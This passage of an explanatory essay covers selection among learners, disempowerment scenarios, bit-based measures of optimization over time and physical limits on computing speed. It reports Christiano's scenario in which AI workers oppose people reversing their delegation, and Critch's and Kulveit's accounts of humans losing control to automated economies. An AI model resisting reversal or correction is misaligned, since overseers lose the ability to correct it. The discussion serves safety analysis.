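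That explanation requires intervals of at least two steps, yet cooperation also appeared with intervals of one. Krueger and colleagues suggest that correlation also contributes, because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago too, and so tends to have a higher reward. They tested the two explanations separately. When they replaced population-based training with an outer algorithm that maximized total reward over the interval, cooperation appeared only with intervals longer than one step. When they removed the outer algorithm and used Q-learning, which estimates the reward of each action from experience, 10 of 30 learners still mostly cooperated. For this to happen, the researchers had to give the learner an artificial memory of a defection that went badly and start it from a cooperative state. Otherwise, it always learned to defect.

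The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to whichever learner arrives next, so selection no longer rewards cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level of ordinary algorithms, although cooperation still reached as much as 20% with ten learners and one-step intervals.

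Context swapping didn't help in a more realistic simulation, in which a recommender chose among ten types of article for ten types of user. Showing an article made that type of user more interested in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. Context swapping had no significant effect on these changes. Krueger and colleagues think the method suits this setting poorly because the copies of the environment drift apart, and the best behaviour in one may be wrong in another. Real audiences also differ, so swapping between them could have the same problem.

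Users in the simulation change by design, so it can't be used to estimate how much real recommenders change people. The results suggest that selection can speed up such a change without anyone altering the learner's objective. Developers who train several models and keep the best one also select among learners. They usually compare far fewer candidates, which should weaken the effect, since large populations mattered in the experiments.

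### Steps that hand on a changed world

Chains of people can also find solutions that no member of the chain could have planned. In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024), Högberg, Lombard and colleagues asked 90 people to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by moving a weight along each of its four spokes. Each weight had 12 possible positions, giving 20,736 combinations. The participants worked in 18 chains of five. Each person had five attempts before passing two configurations, their times and a short written theory to the next person.

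The chains came close to the wheel's theoretical maximum speed by the fourth person, after at most 20 attempts. Two earlier versions of the experiment, by laboratories in Lille and Lyon, had the same result. It made little difference whether people passed on their two best configurations or their last two. Newcomers often did slightly worse on their first attempt, apparently because they tried their own ideas before relying on what they had inherited.

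Researchers disagree about how much the participants understood. The Lille group credited copying and gradual improvement, while the Lyon group gave more weight to each person's technical reasoning. Högberg and colleagues argue that the experiment can't settle the matter because it measures only behaviour. Either way, nobody had to plan five people ahead. But everyone wanted a faster wheel and could measure their success accurately with the clock. The experiment is therefore good evidence that short steps can add up, but not that they drift towards outcomes nobody wants.

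The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues in *What failure looks like* (2019) that such drift is likely when the measure is poor. Trial and error works for goals that people can measure soon, such as persuading Bob to vote for Alice, but not for helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants. Machine learning makes the measurable goals much easier to pursue, so companies get better at raising profits and police forces at reducing complaints, whether or not customers and citizens are better off. People can correct the measures for a while. Christiano expects that the corrections will eventually become so complicated that they too depend on trial and error, and that there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

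In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch gives a reason why the drift might be hard to stop. In his story, companies automate their management because companies that don't automate fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other until they no longer need people, and they end up using the resources that people need to survive. In a second version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in a third, banks automate instead of being bypassed. All three versions end the same way because competition rewards faster production, whoever provides it.

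Critch compares the economy to a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others carry on and the straggler catches up, and it doesn't matter who is in front. By this analogy, making one company's AI safe would not change the economy's overall direction. Flint defines an optimizing system by whether it returns to its course after a disturbance, which seems to cover Critch's example even though no company aims for the final outcome.

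Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence over the economy even if no AI seeks power, because that influence comes from the economy's dependence on their work and spending. Labour has received about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of that output. A company that replaces workers with AI lowers its own costs, but if all companies do so, people lose the income that lets them influence what the economy produces. Expected automation has a similar effect, because it gives people less reason to train for jobs that may disappear.

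One objection is that people would notice and resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues count only the feedback that makes matters worse, leaving out political opposition, open conflict and other feedback that would slow the process. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, and competitors to displace those who hold out. Another objection is that a fully automated company could keep serving its owners and still trade as profitably as any other, in which case competition alone wouldn't push human interests aside.

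Both objections have merit, and the evidence so far doesn't settle the dispute. Labour's share of output stayed stable through a century of automation, so those figures show what people could lose but aren't evidence that the loss has begun. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complex ones, while AI could compete with people at almost all mental work.

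### When chains succeed and when they stick

A series of short-sighted steps can reach a distant outcome if every step along the way improves the local signal. It gets stuck where the only way forward is through something worse. Suppose four designs score 3, 5, 4 and 9, and each differs from the next by a single change. Someone who starts at 3 and accepts only improvements will move to 5 and stop, because reaching 9 requires accepting the 4 first.

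A designer could cross such a valley by looking two changes ahead, or by occasionally accepting a worse design to see where it leads. A better signal removes the valley. In the six-cell corridor, for example, the raw rewards form a valley four moves wide, which the value function turns into a steady climb. Selection can also cross a valley if enough steps pass before it compares results. In the prisoner's dilemma of Krueger and colleagues, cooperation loses half a point for one step and then brings a larger gain, so two steps were enough for it to come out ahead.

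A short-sighted choice does more harm when it can't be undone. If one technology earns 6 a year now and can never earn more than 7, while another earns 4 now but could earn 20 after some development, a short-sighted buyer chooses the first. If switching later is cheap, the mistake costs only a few years' income. But if the buyer has rebuilt everything around the first technology, they may never be able to switch to the better one.

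In bacteria, much can depend on early evolutionary steps. Koskella (2014), in *Research highlights for issue 3*, describes reruns of a long evolution experiment with *E. coli* in which populations repeatedly followed the same evolutionary path once certain "potentiating" mutations were present. Akst, in *Evolvability, observed*, reports that the most successful strains in a long-term *E. coli* experiment were those with the greatest potential for further adaptation. A strain with the best mutations at a given moment may therefore still lose to one with more potential to adapt.

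Christiano fears that people could take an irreversible step of this kind with AI. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast on AI safety, he imagined people delegating work to something like 100 billion AI workers. He said it might become impossible to reverse that decision, because by then almost everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI that opposed the reversal.

### Where the long reach comes from

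If someone moved the prize to the other end of the corridor after the values had been calculated, the agent would still walk right, because its one-step comparison would not have changed. A test of how many steps the agent looks ahead would correctly return one, but that result would not help predict where the agent goes.

The agent's reach of 11 moves comes from its values. Someone could measure it by placing the prize progressively farther away, recalculating the values each time, and noting when the agent stops setting out. Reading the reward function may not be enough, because the same information can be stored elsewhere. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner given bonus rewards based on a potential makes the same updates as one that gets no bonus but starts with the potential built into its value estimates. Someone who checked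 only the rewards would find a long-range signal in the first learner and miss it in the second. The foresight can also come from a person, as in MONA, a training method in which an overseer approves single steps.

When selection among learners produces behaviour that serves distant outcomes, the discount factor is a poor guide to the effective horizon. The learners that Krueger and colleagues studied had γ = 0 even when they invested in the future. Their effective horizon depended on the period over which the outer selection process compared results, and on the chance that a learner would benefit from its own investments. To find this horizon, an evaluator would need to know how the developer chose among learners. The evaluator could then change the comparison period or swap the learners' environments and see whether the behaviour changed.

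In Critch's economy, every company might plan only one quarter ahead, and testing each one separately would reveal nothing unusual. The tendency toward a distant outcome would appear only when testing the whole economy, for example if one company stopped automating and its competitors took over its business. A ban on long-term planning agents, such as Cohen and colleagues propose, would not stop this process. Critch would try to weaken the competitive pressure as well as make the individual systems safe.

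## Measuring optimization over whole trajectories

Testing a whole economy for drift, or any system for a long reach, requires scoring the intermediate states as well as the final one. Yudkowsky's formula can do this if the baseline covers whole trajectories instead of final states. This baseline describes how the world would move from state to state without the optimizer, which engineers call its passive dynamics. The target becomes a set of trajectories, and the score is still minus the base-2 logarithm of the target's baseline probability.

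### Deadlines

Suppose that, without an optimizer, the world has a 1/1024 chance of hitting the target at each step. Its chance of missing t times in a row is (1023/1024)ᵗ, so

score for arriving by step t = −log₂(1 − (1023/1024)ᵗ)

| Deadline (step) | Baseline chance of arriving in time | Score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 6.7 |
| 100 | 9.3% | 3.4 |
| 1,024 | 63% | 0.7 |

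This separates the two systems that each scored 10 bits, one after an hour and the other after a year. If the world has one chance an hour to reach the target, reaching it within the first hour still scores 10 bits. Reaching it within a year scores less than a thousandth of a bit, because the world would almost certainly have reached it by then anyway.

The arrival time can serve as the deadline, so nobody has to choose one in advance. The score then reflects how unlikely the baseline was to arrive at least as early. For example, a system that arrives at step 37 scores 4.8 bits.

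How fast the score falls depends entirely on the passive dynamics. If the post always delivers a parcel on day 5, a courier who delivers it that day scores zero, while one who delivers it on day 4 gets an infinite score. In practice, the post has a small chance of being early, and the courier's score depends on an estimate of that chance.

### Holding a target

Reaching a result on time doesn't guarantee that it lasts. Suppose a switch starts in the good position and vibration flips it with probability 0.1 at each step. After 20 steps, the starting position has almost no effect, and the baseline chance of finding the switch in the good position is 50.6%. Being in the good position at step 20 therefore counts as about 1 bit of optimization. Staying there for all 20 steps has a baseline chance of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, and counts as about 3 bits.

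Keeping the lake from the earlier example, whose state each day was independent of the day before, clean for 20 days would score 20 bits. Holding the switch in place scores much less because it tends to stay where it is. If it flipped with probability 0.01 at each step, holding it for 20 steps would score only 0.3 bits. The score for holding a state therefore measures how unlikely that state was to persist without intervention.

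A target can combine arrival and holding by specifying a region for each time, such as "anywhere until step 5, then the good position until step 20". A switch that starts in the bad position scores 3.9 bits on this target. For a switch that starts in the good position, a looser target that allows it to be in the bad position at a single step out of 20 lowers the score from 3.0 bits to 2.6.

### Splitting the score into steps

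The chance of meeting a series of targets is the chance of meeting the first, times the chance of meeting the second given that the first was met, and so on. Logarithms turn this product into a sum:

score = b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ

Here bₜ is −log₂ of the baseline chance that the trajectory is in the region for step t, given that it was in the right region at every earlier step. This chain rule holds whether or not the steps are independent. Each step of holding the switch adds −log₂ 0.9, or 0.15 bits. In the combined example, being in the good position at step 5 contributes 1.6 bits, and the next 15 steps together contribute 2.3 bits.

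Ignoring the condition in the rule and adding up separate scores for being in the good position at each of the 20 steps gives about 15 bits, five times the correct figure. This total counts the same steering repeatedly, because a switch in the good position now will probably still be there at the next step.

The rule shows when the baseline would have gone wrong, which may not be when the optimizer acted. If someone tapes the switch in place, they act once, but the score keeps rising by 0.15 bits a step for as long as the tape holds.

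### Comparing distributions of trajectories

These scores suit a system that succeeds. For one that sometimes fails, the natural comparison is between the trajectories it tends to produce and those the passive dynamics would produce. Relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence, does this:

relative entropy = average of log₂ (probability with the controller ÷ probability without it)

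The average is over the trajectories that occur with the controller. Like the score, it splits into a sum over steps.

*Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) uses this quantity as the cost of control. The agent can choose any probabilities for the next state, as long as it doesn't make an impossible transition possible. Its cost at each step is the relative entropy between its chosen probabilities and the passive ones, plus a cost for being in an undesirable state.

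In Todorov's coin example, heads costs 1 and tails costs nothing. Leaving a fair coin alone has an expected cost of 0.5. Forcing tails costs 0.69 (one bit, expressed in nats), which is more than leaving the coin alone. The best choice is to bias the coin so that heads comes up 27% of the time, for a total expected cost of 0.38.

Relative entropy is closely connected to the scores for deadlines and holding. A controller that must always produce a trajectory in a target set, but otherwise disturbs the world as little as possible, rules out every trajectory outside the set and keeps the rest in their original proportions. If the set had a baseline probability of 1/8, each remaining trajectory becomes eight times as likely, so the relative entropy is 3 bits, the same as the score. *Online Markov decision processes with Kullback-Leibler control cost* (2014) gives the general version, in which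 the optimal control reweights the passive probabilities and the minimum value of the objective is minus the logarithm of the sum that normalizes them.

A controller can also depart from the passive dynamics for no benefit. In the deadline example, arriving by step 100 is worth 3.4 bits. A controller that always arrives at exactly step 100 has a relative entropy of 10.1 bits, because it also prevents every earlier arrival. Relative entropy therefore measures how much a system changes the course of events, including any changes that do not help it reach its target.

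The measures also differ for unreliable systems. In *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*, Chattopadhyay (2026) proposes measuring intelligence by "lift", the factor by which a system raises the probability of trajectories that are rare in the passive dynamics but valid by some stated criterion. A system that raises the probability of a target from 1/1024 to 1/2 has a lift of 512, or 9 bits. Chattopadhyay proves a bound under which the relative entropy need only be 4 bits, because the system can leave the world much as it was in the runs that fail.

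The gap matters to anyone who relies on the system or defends against it. Halving the chance of success lowers the logarithm of the multiplier by only 1 bit, however large the multiplier was. A system that hits a one-in-a-million target 1% of the time still scores more than 13 bits, so reports should give the success rate alongside the score.

### How much information holding requires

Some systems move further and further from their target unless a controller keeps correcting them. Control theory gives a minimum rate at which the controller of such a system must receive information. In the simplest case, the system is described by a single number, its distance from the target. At each step, this distance grows by a factor of a, a random disturbance adds to it, and the controller subtracts a correction.

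Suppose the controller knows only that the distance lies within some interval. One step later the interval is a times as wide. A message of R bits can at best tell the controller which of 2ᴿ equal pieces contains the true value. The uncertainty stays bounded only if the messages shrink the interval at least as fast as the system stretches it, so

bits needed per step ≥ log₂ a

By the data-rate theorem, a controller facing several independent growing errors needs a data rate of at least the sum of the logarithms of their growth factors. Errors that shrink on their own add nothing to this sum. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) reviews the many versions of the theorem. It also warns that staying near a point and staying inside a larger region are different problems in nonlinear systems, although the same answer covers both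 in linear systems.

*Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) gives the smallest number of possible messages a controller needs to stabilize the system when it receives one message from a fixed set at every step. That number is the whole-number part of a, plus 1. For any a from 1 up to but not including 2, two possible messages are enough, which is one bit per step.

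For example, suppose a = 1.5, disturbances are at most 1 unit, and the system is at most 4 units from the target in either direction. The message specifies only which side of the target the system is on. If it is on the positive side, multiplying by 1.5 puts the distance between 0 and 6, so the controller subtracts 3. This leaves the system at most 3 units from the target, and a disturbance adds at most 1 unit, so the distance never exceeds 4.

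This simple scheme fails if disturbances can occasionally be very large. Kostina and colleagues therefore use some messages to check whether the system is still within bounds. If it isn't, the controller searches ever larger intervals until it finds the system, then resumes normal corrections.

The rate at which a controller needs information doesn't depend on the length of a step. The controller described earlier, whose errors double every two days, needs half a bit a day if it makes daily corrections. With weekly corrections it needs 3.5 bits a week, which is the same rate, although the system drifts further between corrections. If errors doubled every two minutes instead, the controller would need 1,440 times as much information a day. A controller that can't take in information that fast won't stay on target, however far ahead it plans.

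These bits measure information received, whereas the earlier ones measure improbability. Tape can hold a switch in place without receiving any information. Harwood explains a 2004 paper by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd that connects the two measures by comparing "blind" controllers with "sighted" ones. Touchette and Lloyd proved that a sighted controller can reduce a system's disorder by at most n bits more than the best blind one can, where n is the number of bits of information it gains about the system.

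### Proposals from agent foundations

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what agents and optimizers are. Dovetail, a research group in this field, explains its ideas in a wiki that Alex Altair says, in *About this wiki*, he wrote alone at first. The page *Order-theoretic optimization* starts from two orderings, one of states from worse to better and one of moments from earlier to later. Together they are enough to tell whether a trajectory moves to better states over time.

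They aren't enough to tell which of two trajectories is climbing more strongly, as the page acknowledges. Suppose one system moves the world from bad to fair and another moves it from fair to good. Either system can come out ahead, depending on the baseline probabilities:

| Baseline chance of bad, fair, good | Bad to fair | Fair to good |
|---|---|---|
| 12/16, 2/16, 2/16 | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| 8/16, 7/16, 1/16 | 1 bit | 3 bits |

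Both baselines are compatible with the same ranking of states. Similarly, the order of events does not determine how fast a trajectory runs. A film of the trajectory shows the same events in the same order at normal speed and at double speed, so comparing speeds requires durations.

Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) supplies the probabilities. It uses Yudkowsky's score for each state and measures the optimization between two moments as the difference between their states' scores. In *Draft: The optimization toolbox*, Altair proposes dividing this difference by the time taken, by analogy with physical power, which is energy per unit of time. Altair also suggests subtracting the change that would have happened by default. If a pond's clarity rises by 4 bits in a month on its own and by 6 bits with a filter, the filter contributed 2 bits.

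*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) discusses how to rate a system that runs indefinitely. Rating it at a single moment makes the result depend on an arbitrary choice of moment. Ranks can't be averaged over time either, because they only give an order. The remaining option is to compare systems at a chosen point in their distributions of ranks, such as the best, the median or the worst. Suppose one system reaches rank 9 on one day and rank 2 on every other day, while another stays at rank 6. Comparing their best ranks favors the first system for its brief peak, while comparing their worst or median ranks favors the second, which is more stable.

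The essay's alternative is to run a reference agent, perhaps one that does nothing, and use it to compute a baseline for each time step. Each state then has a score in bits, and the analyst can add the scores with a discount factor. But this turns optimization into maximizing reward, which the essay counts against the ordering approach. The sum also counts persistent states repeatedly, as in the 15-bit total for the switch. That is reasonable if each good day is valuable in itself, but the total no longer measures how improbable the whole trajectory was.

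Altair commented that there is no need to combine scores across a trajectory, because the quality of the later states makes the quality of the earlier ones irrelevant. If an agent values the memory of some event, that memory is part of its final state. This works when everything that matters leaves a trace that the ordering takes into account, but it would give no weight to a month of pain that nobody remembers afterwards.

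J. Bostock's causal version requires knowing which events can influence which, but not when they happen. It compares how strongly an earlier event affects a later one when the optimizer can respond and when its response is held fixed. Suppose a cold front would lower a room's temperature by 8 degrees if the heater's output didn't change, but lowers it by only 1 degree when a thermostat controls the heater. The thermostat reduces the effect eightfold, which is 3 bits. Because the measure doesn't use absolute time, it gives the same score to a thermostat that responds in a minute and one that takes an hour, if both leave the room 1 degree cooler at the later event.

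*Robust Constraint*, an unfinished note, makes duration part of the definition. A set of constraints robustly constrains a system for time t at quality p if every state the system could be in after t steps has a quality of at least p. The motivation is that people who carve a stone usually don't want it to dissolve a moment later. Like *The ground of optimization*, the note makes resistance to disturbances central.

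The definition has two weaknesses. The note describes it as keeping the system in the target region for a desired time, but the formula checks only the states after exactly t steps. For the switch, one reading gives 1 bit and the other gives 3. Requiring good states at every step up to t would correct this. The definition also ignores how likely each outcome is, so a one-in-a-billion chance of failure disqualifies a system just as a 50% chance does. The note suggests adding probabilities as an extension.

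A bottle cap passes easily because it keeps the water in the bottle for years. Dovetail's page *Defining optimization* uses the cap as a hard case because most people wouldn't call it an optimizer. The holding score has the same problem, since it gives the cap more bits for each day the bottle might otherwise have spilled. *Robust Constraint* partly avoids this problem by referring to constraint rather than purpose. Excluding the cap requires a further test, such as whether it would still keep the water in if its surroundings changed.

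### How the choices affect the score

Every trajectory score requires a model of the passive dynamics, and reasonable models can differ widely. In Todorov's continuous version, pushing with force u for time h adds a relative entropy of hu²/(2σ²) nats, where σ is the strength of the random noise. Holding a push of 1 for 10 seconds adds 7 bits at σ = 1 and 29 bits at σ = 0.5. A sailor who holds the rudder the same way gets four times the score on a sea with half the noise, because random motion would be less likely to produce the same course.

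Chattopadhyay's comparison of human and AI writing shows how much a score can depend on the baseline. It treats about 5 × 10²¹ interpretable English sentences as equally likely and estimates that 10 million of them are exemplary. An expert who always writes exemplary sentences then scores about 49 bits. If the baseline were instead the work of competent writers, and one sentence in a thousand met the standard, the same expert would score about 10 bits.

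Chattopadhyay uses the unpredictability of GPT-5's prose, not how often it writes exemplary sentences, to infer that OpenAI's model scores 3 bits below the expert. Its prose has 0.74 bits of unpredictability per character, against 0.77 for books from Project Gutenberg, a difference of 3 bits over 100 characters. Unpredictability is a poor measure of quality, since this correction alone would put random typing above the expert.

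The time step matters as well. Suppose the flips of the switch come from vibration that acts continuously, with the same net chance of a change over each full step. The score for finding it in the good position at every check over 20 steps depends on how often someone looks:

| Checks | Score (bits) |
|---|---|
| Only at step 20 | 0.98 |
| Every 10 steps | 1.71 |
| Every 5 steps | 2.36 |
| Every step | 3.04 |
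| Twice a step | 3.13 |
| Continuously | 3.22 |

More frequent checks catch brief departures, but here the score approaches a limit as the checks become more frequent. If the state at each check is instead an independent coin toss under the baseline, doubling the number of checks doubles the score. A physical system's state can't become independent of its earlier state arbitrarily fast, so a score that grows without limit is a sign that the baseline is unrealistic.

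The size of the target region can matter more than either. Suppose a marker on a long row of squares moves one square left or right at random at every step. Over a long run, keeping it within two adjacent squares counts as 1 bit of optimization per step. With three squares, this falls to 0.5 bits, and with nine, to 0.07. These figures come from the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of passive probabilities for moves within the region. *Latent Kullback Leibler Control for Continuous-State Systems using Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2014) uses the same mathematics to find the best control for tasks that never end.

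Measures of ability, as opposed to achievement, have this problem too. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) uses empowerment, which measures how many distinguishable states an agent could reliably bring about within a given number of steps. An agent that can set a room to any of eight temperatures in that time has 3 bits of empowerment. If its sensors could distinguish 16 temperatures in the same range, it might have 4 bits. The paper therefore requires researchers to state the resolution and keep it fixed when they compare systems.

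### Targets chosen afterwards

In the example of the 30 coin flips, someone names the target after seeing the result. This problem gets worse as trajectories get longer, because 100 tosses score 100 bits. It also arises when the target is a region for each time step, since an observer can draw a narrow tube around whatever path the system took.

The simplest protection is to state the target regions before the system runs. If that is impossible, the observer can list candidate targets in advance and lower the score to account for choosing among them. With N candidates, the baseline has at most an N/2ᵇ chance of meeting at least one that scores b bits or more. Choosing the best of 1,024 candidates therefore requires subtracting 10 bits from its score, so an apparent 15 bits becomes 5.

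Another approach subtracts the length of the target's description from its score. An arbitrary sequence of 100 tosses takes about 100 bits to describe, which cancels its 100-bit score. If "heads every time" takes 20 bits to describe in an agreed language, it keeps 80 bits. The result depends somewhat on the language, but for long trajectories the choice of language usually matters much less than whether the pattern is simple or arbitrary.

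An analyst can also make the same optimizer look negligible or enormously strong by choosing the time span after the fact. The wiki's *Defining optimization* discusses ergodic systems, which eventually pass through all their possible states. Given enough time, such a system would reach any target of reasonable size unaided. As the span lengthens, the score for reaching the target therefore falls towards zero, while the score for staying there grows without limit.

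### What one total hides

A system can score 10 bits by reaching a 1/1024 target at the first step, and a piece of tape can score the same by holding a switch for 66 steps. The chain rule distinguishes these cases by dividing the score among the steps. All the bits fall on one step in the first case and are spread evenly over the run in the second.

Totals based only on the first and last states hide even more. The invented figures below illustrate the three kinds of curve Altair sketches. Each number is the state's score at that step.

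| System | Step 0 | Step 5 | Step 9 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady improver | 3 | 6 | 11 | 13 |
| Investor | 3 | 1 | 9 | 13 |
| Late riser | 3 | 3 | 3 | 13 |

All three gain 10 bits in 10 steps, so their average speeds are equal. The investor accepts worse states early in return for better ones later. The late riser seems to do nothing until the last step, perhaps because it is gathering resources that the ordering of states doesn't reflect.

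Altair's state scores leave out preparation by design. In one of his examples, a rocket must bring samples back to Earth from another planet. While the rocket stands ready for launch, its state ranks no higher than if it had exploded, because the samples are not on Earth in either case. A value function would distinguish the two, but calculating it requires a forecast of what the rocket will do next. Without such a forecast, an observer who checked at step 5 would rate the investor as failing and the late riser as idle. If the next check came at step 9, the observer would have only one step's warning of the late riser's jump.

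## Physical limits on the speed of computing and acting

How much warning a single step gives depends on how long the step lasts in outside time. Physics sets a minimum time for every elementary operation, but other delays limit speed well before that minimum does. In computers, most of these delays come from heat and moving data. A system that acts on the world also has to wait for other machines, experiments and construction.

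### Energy and the fastest possible computer

A computer works by changing its parts from one distinguishable state to another, for example from 0 to 1. The Margolus–Levitin theorem, a result in quantum mechanics, limits how fast any physical system can do this. If the system's average energy above its lowest possible level is E, each change takes at least

shortest time = πħ ÷ 2E

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. More energy allows faster changes, and a system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second.

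In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd applied the theorem to a one-kilogram, one-litre computer. If it could use all of its mass as energy for computing (E = mc², about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules), it could perform about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. A common estimate for the human brain is 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second. Even if each of those took a million elementary operations, Lloyd's computer could match more than 10²⁹ brains.

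No practical machine comes near this figure, because nearly all the energy in ordinary matter is held in the mass of its particles. Releasing it would turn the computer into a plasma at about 600 million degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one operation in 10 billion went wrong, correcting the errors would require about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the output of the Sun.

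Ordinary chips also use many electrons to represent each bit, which makes them reliable but wasteful. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, estimate that a modern transistor uses about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation. The theorem would allow a device with that much energy to perform 6 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, hundreds of millions of times the clock rate of the chips that run AI models.

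Lloyd also describes a less extreme computer, made of ordinary matter, that stores one bit in each atomic nucleus. It could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. But if data moved in and out at 10¹² bits a second, a computer with 10²³ bits of memory would need thousands of years to read and rewrite all of it once.

Under the Margolus–Levitin theorem, dividing the energy among more components doesn't raise the maximum total number of operations per second. If a thousand components share the energy equally, each can work only a thousandth as fast as a single component with all of it. The limit on total speed is therefore the same for a few fast components as for many slow ones, but heat gives the slow ones an advantage.

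### The cost of erasing a bit

Landauer's principle is that erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The fundamental laws of physics preserve information, so a computer can't destroy a bit. The information ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

The principle covers only operations that lose information. NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses none, because the input can be worked out from the output. AND, which outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1, loses information because three different pairs of inputs produce an output of 0. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can carry out any computation using only reversible steps, so there is no minimum amount of heat that computation itself must release. But real computers make errors, and removing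 them means erasing bits.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, used Landauer's principle to estimate how much more efficient AI chips could become. They assume that one arithmetic operation on 8-bit numbers erases about 10 bits. At the Landauer limit, one joule would then be enough for 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 3 million times as many as today. They cite an estimate that the current kind of chip technology can become only about 200 times more efficient. At the Landauer limit, the 700 watts that an Nvidia H100 chip uses would be enough for about 20 million times the estimated computation of a brain.

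A device can reach Landauer's minimum only by erasing the bit extremely slowly. Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, calculated the cost of doing it in a limited time. Their bit is a tiny particle in a landscape with two valleys. The left valley stands for 0 and the right one for 1. To erase the bit, a controller makes sure that the particle ends up on the left, wherever it started. Friction grows with the particle's speed, so moving it the same distance in half the time takes twice as much work against friction:

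work = kT × (ln 2 + c ÷ duration)

The constant c depends on how far apart the valleys are and how easily the particle moves. In the laboratory experiments that Proesmans and colleagues reviewed, the extra work was three to six times the theoretical optimum.

This result means that a device that erases bits twice as often does twice as much extra work on each one, so the extra work consumes four times as much power. Ten devices that each run at a tenth of that device's speed erase just as many bits with a tenth of the extra power. If a task can be divided, many slow components therefore waste less energy than a few fast ones. If its steps must happen in order, the only way to finish sooner is to run the components faster, which produces more heat.

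The extra work can rise even more steeply for very fast erasure. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Speed limit for a highly irreversible process and tight finite-time Landauer's bound*, studied a bit that jumps between two states. The average rate of jumps sets a shortest possible erasure time, and the extra work grows without limit as the duration approaches it. An erasure that takes 1% longer than the shortest time requires nearly 2.7 times as much extra work as the simple formula predicts.

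Better devices can reduce the extra energy needed to erase a bit quickly, but perhaps not to zero. In the quantum model in *Finite-time Landauer principle beyond weak coupling* (Rolandi and Perarnau-Llobet, 2022), some of this extra energy remains however strongly the bit interacts with its surroundings. The remainder becomes large only when the erasure time approaches ħ/kT, which is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ seconds at room temperature. For an erasure that takes a nanosecond, the unavoidable extra energy is about a ten-thousandth of Landauer's minimum. Today's transistors use tens of thousands of times that minimum, so their heat comes mostly from how engineers build them.

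### Light delay

A signal travelling at the speed of light takes about 67 milliseconds to reach the opposite side of the Earth, 20,000 kilometres along the surface. This delay would seem like 11 minutes to a mind running 10,000 times faster than a human one, as in the argument for speed superintelligence, and a round trip would seem like 22 minutes. People face similar delays when they communicate with spacecraft at Mars. The one-way delay would seem like more than 18 hours to a mind running a million times faster than a human one. Real delays are longer, because light is about a third slower in optical fibre and cables don't follow the shortest route.

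The faster a mind runs, the harder it is to spread over a distance. Copies in London and Sydney could each think quickly, but they would have to wait for each other's signals whenever they made a decision together. Delays also arise inside Lloyd's one-litre computer, where each bit could flip about 10 billion times while light crosses the machine, so its parts would have to do most of their work independently. Lloyd notes that compact computers are better suited to work whose steps must happen in order.

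### Clock speed and thinking speed

*Computational capacity of the universe* (Lloyd, 2001) assumes a clock rate of about a billion ticks a second in a deliberately generous estimate of all the computing ever done. Nvidia's A100, an AI chip released about two decades later, runs at 1.4 billion ticks a second. Clock rates stopped rising quickly in the mid-2000s, when faster switching began to produce more heat than chips could get rid of. Manufacturers have since gained performance mainly by adding units that work in parallel.

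Erdil explains in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* why clock speed is a misleading way to compare the speed of AI and human thought. A billion ticks a second is millions of times the firing rate of a neuron, but one tick is far too short for a useful piece of work. Fetching data from the A100's nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and fetching it from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. The chip needs at least 4.5 microseconds for any matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a neural network, and about 100 microseconds for one large enough to use the hardware efficiently.

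A typical language model has around 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that must happen in order. At 100 microseconds each, 200 multiplications take 20 milliseconds. The model can therefore write about 50 tokens a second, and each token takes about 28 million clock cycles. A chip can work on many requests during those 20 milliseconds, which can make its total output much higher but doesn't speed up a single line of reasoning, because each token depends on the ones before it.

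Erdil's conclusion that there is no meaningful sense in which AI models think faster than people goes too far. A commenter on the essay estimated that 50 tokens a second is roughly 20 words a second, compared with about one for a person typing quickly. The commenter also made the better point that speed and quality trade off, since a model with fewer layers writes faster but worse.

Another commenter, an engineer who works on AI chips, thought special hardware could reach one or two million times the speed of the brain by giving every connection in the network its own circuit. The objection was that a single chip with enough circuits for a brain-sized network would be more than a kilometre across. The time light takes to cross it would limit its clock to about 300,000 ticks a second, only 300 times the commenter's figure for the brain. The engineer suggested using thousands of separate chips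 with optical links instead, which would allow faster clocks, but signals would still take time to pass between chips.

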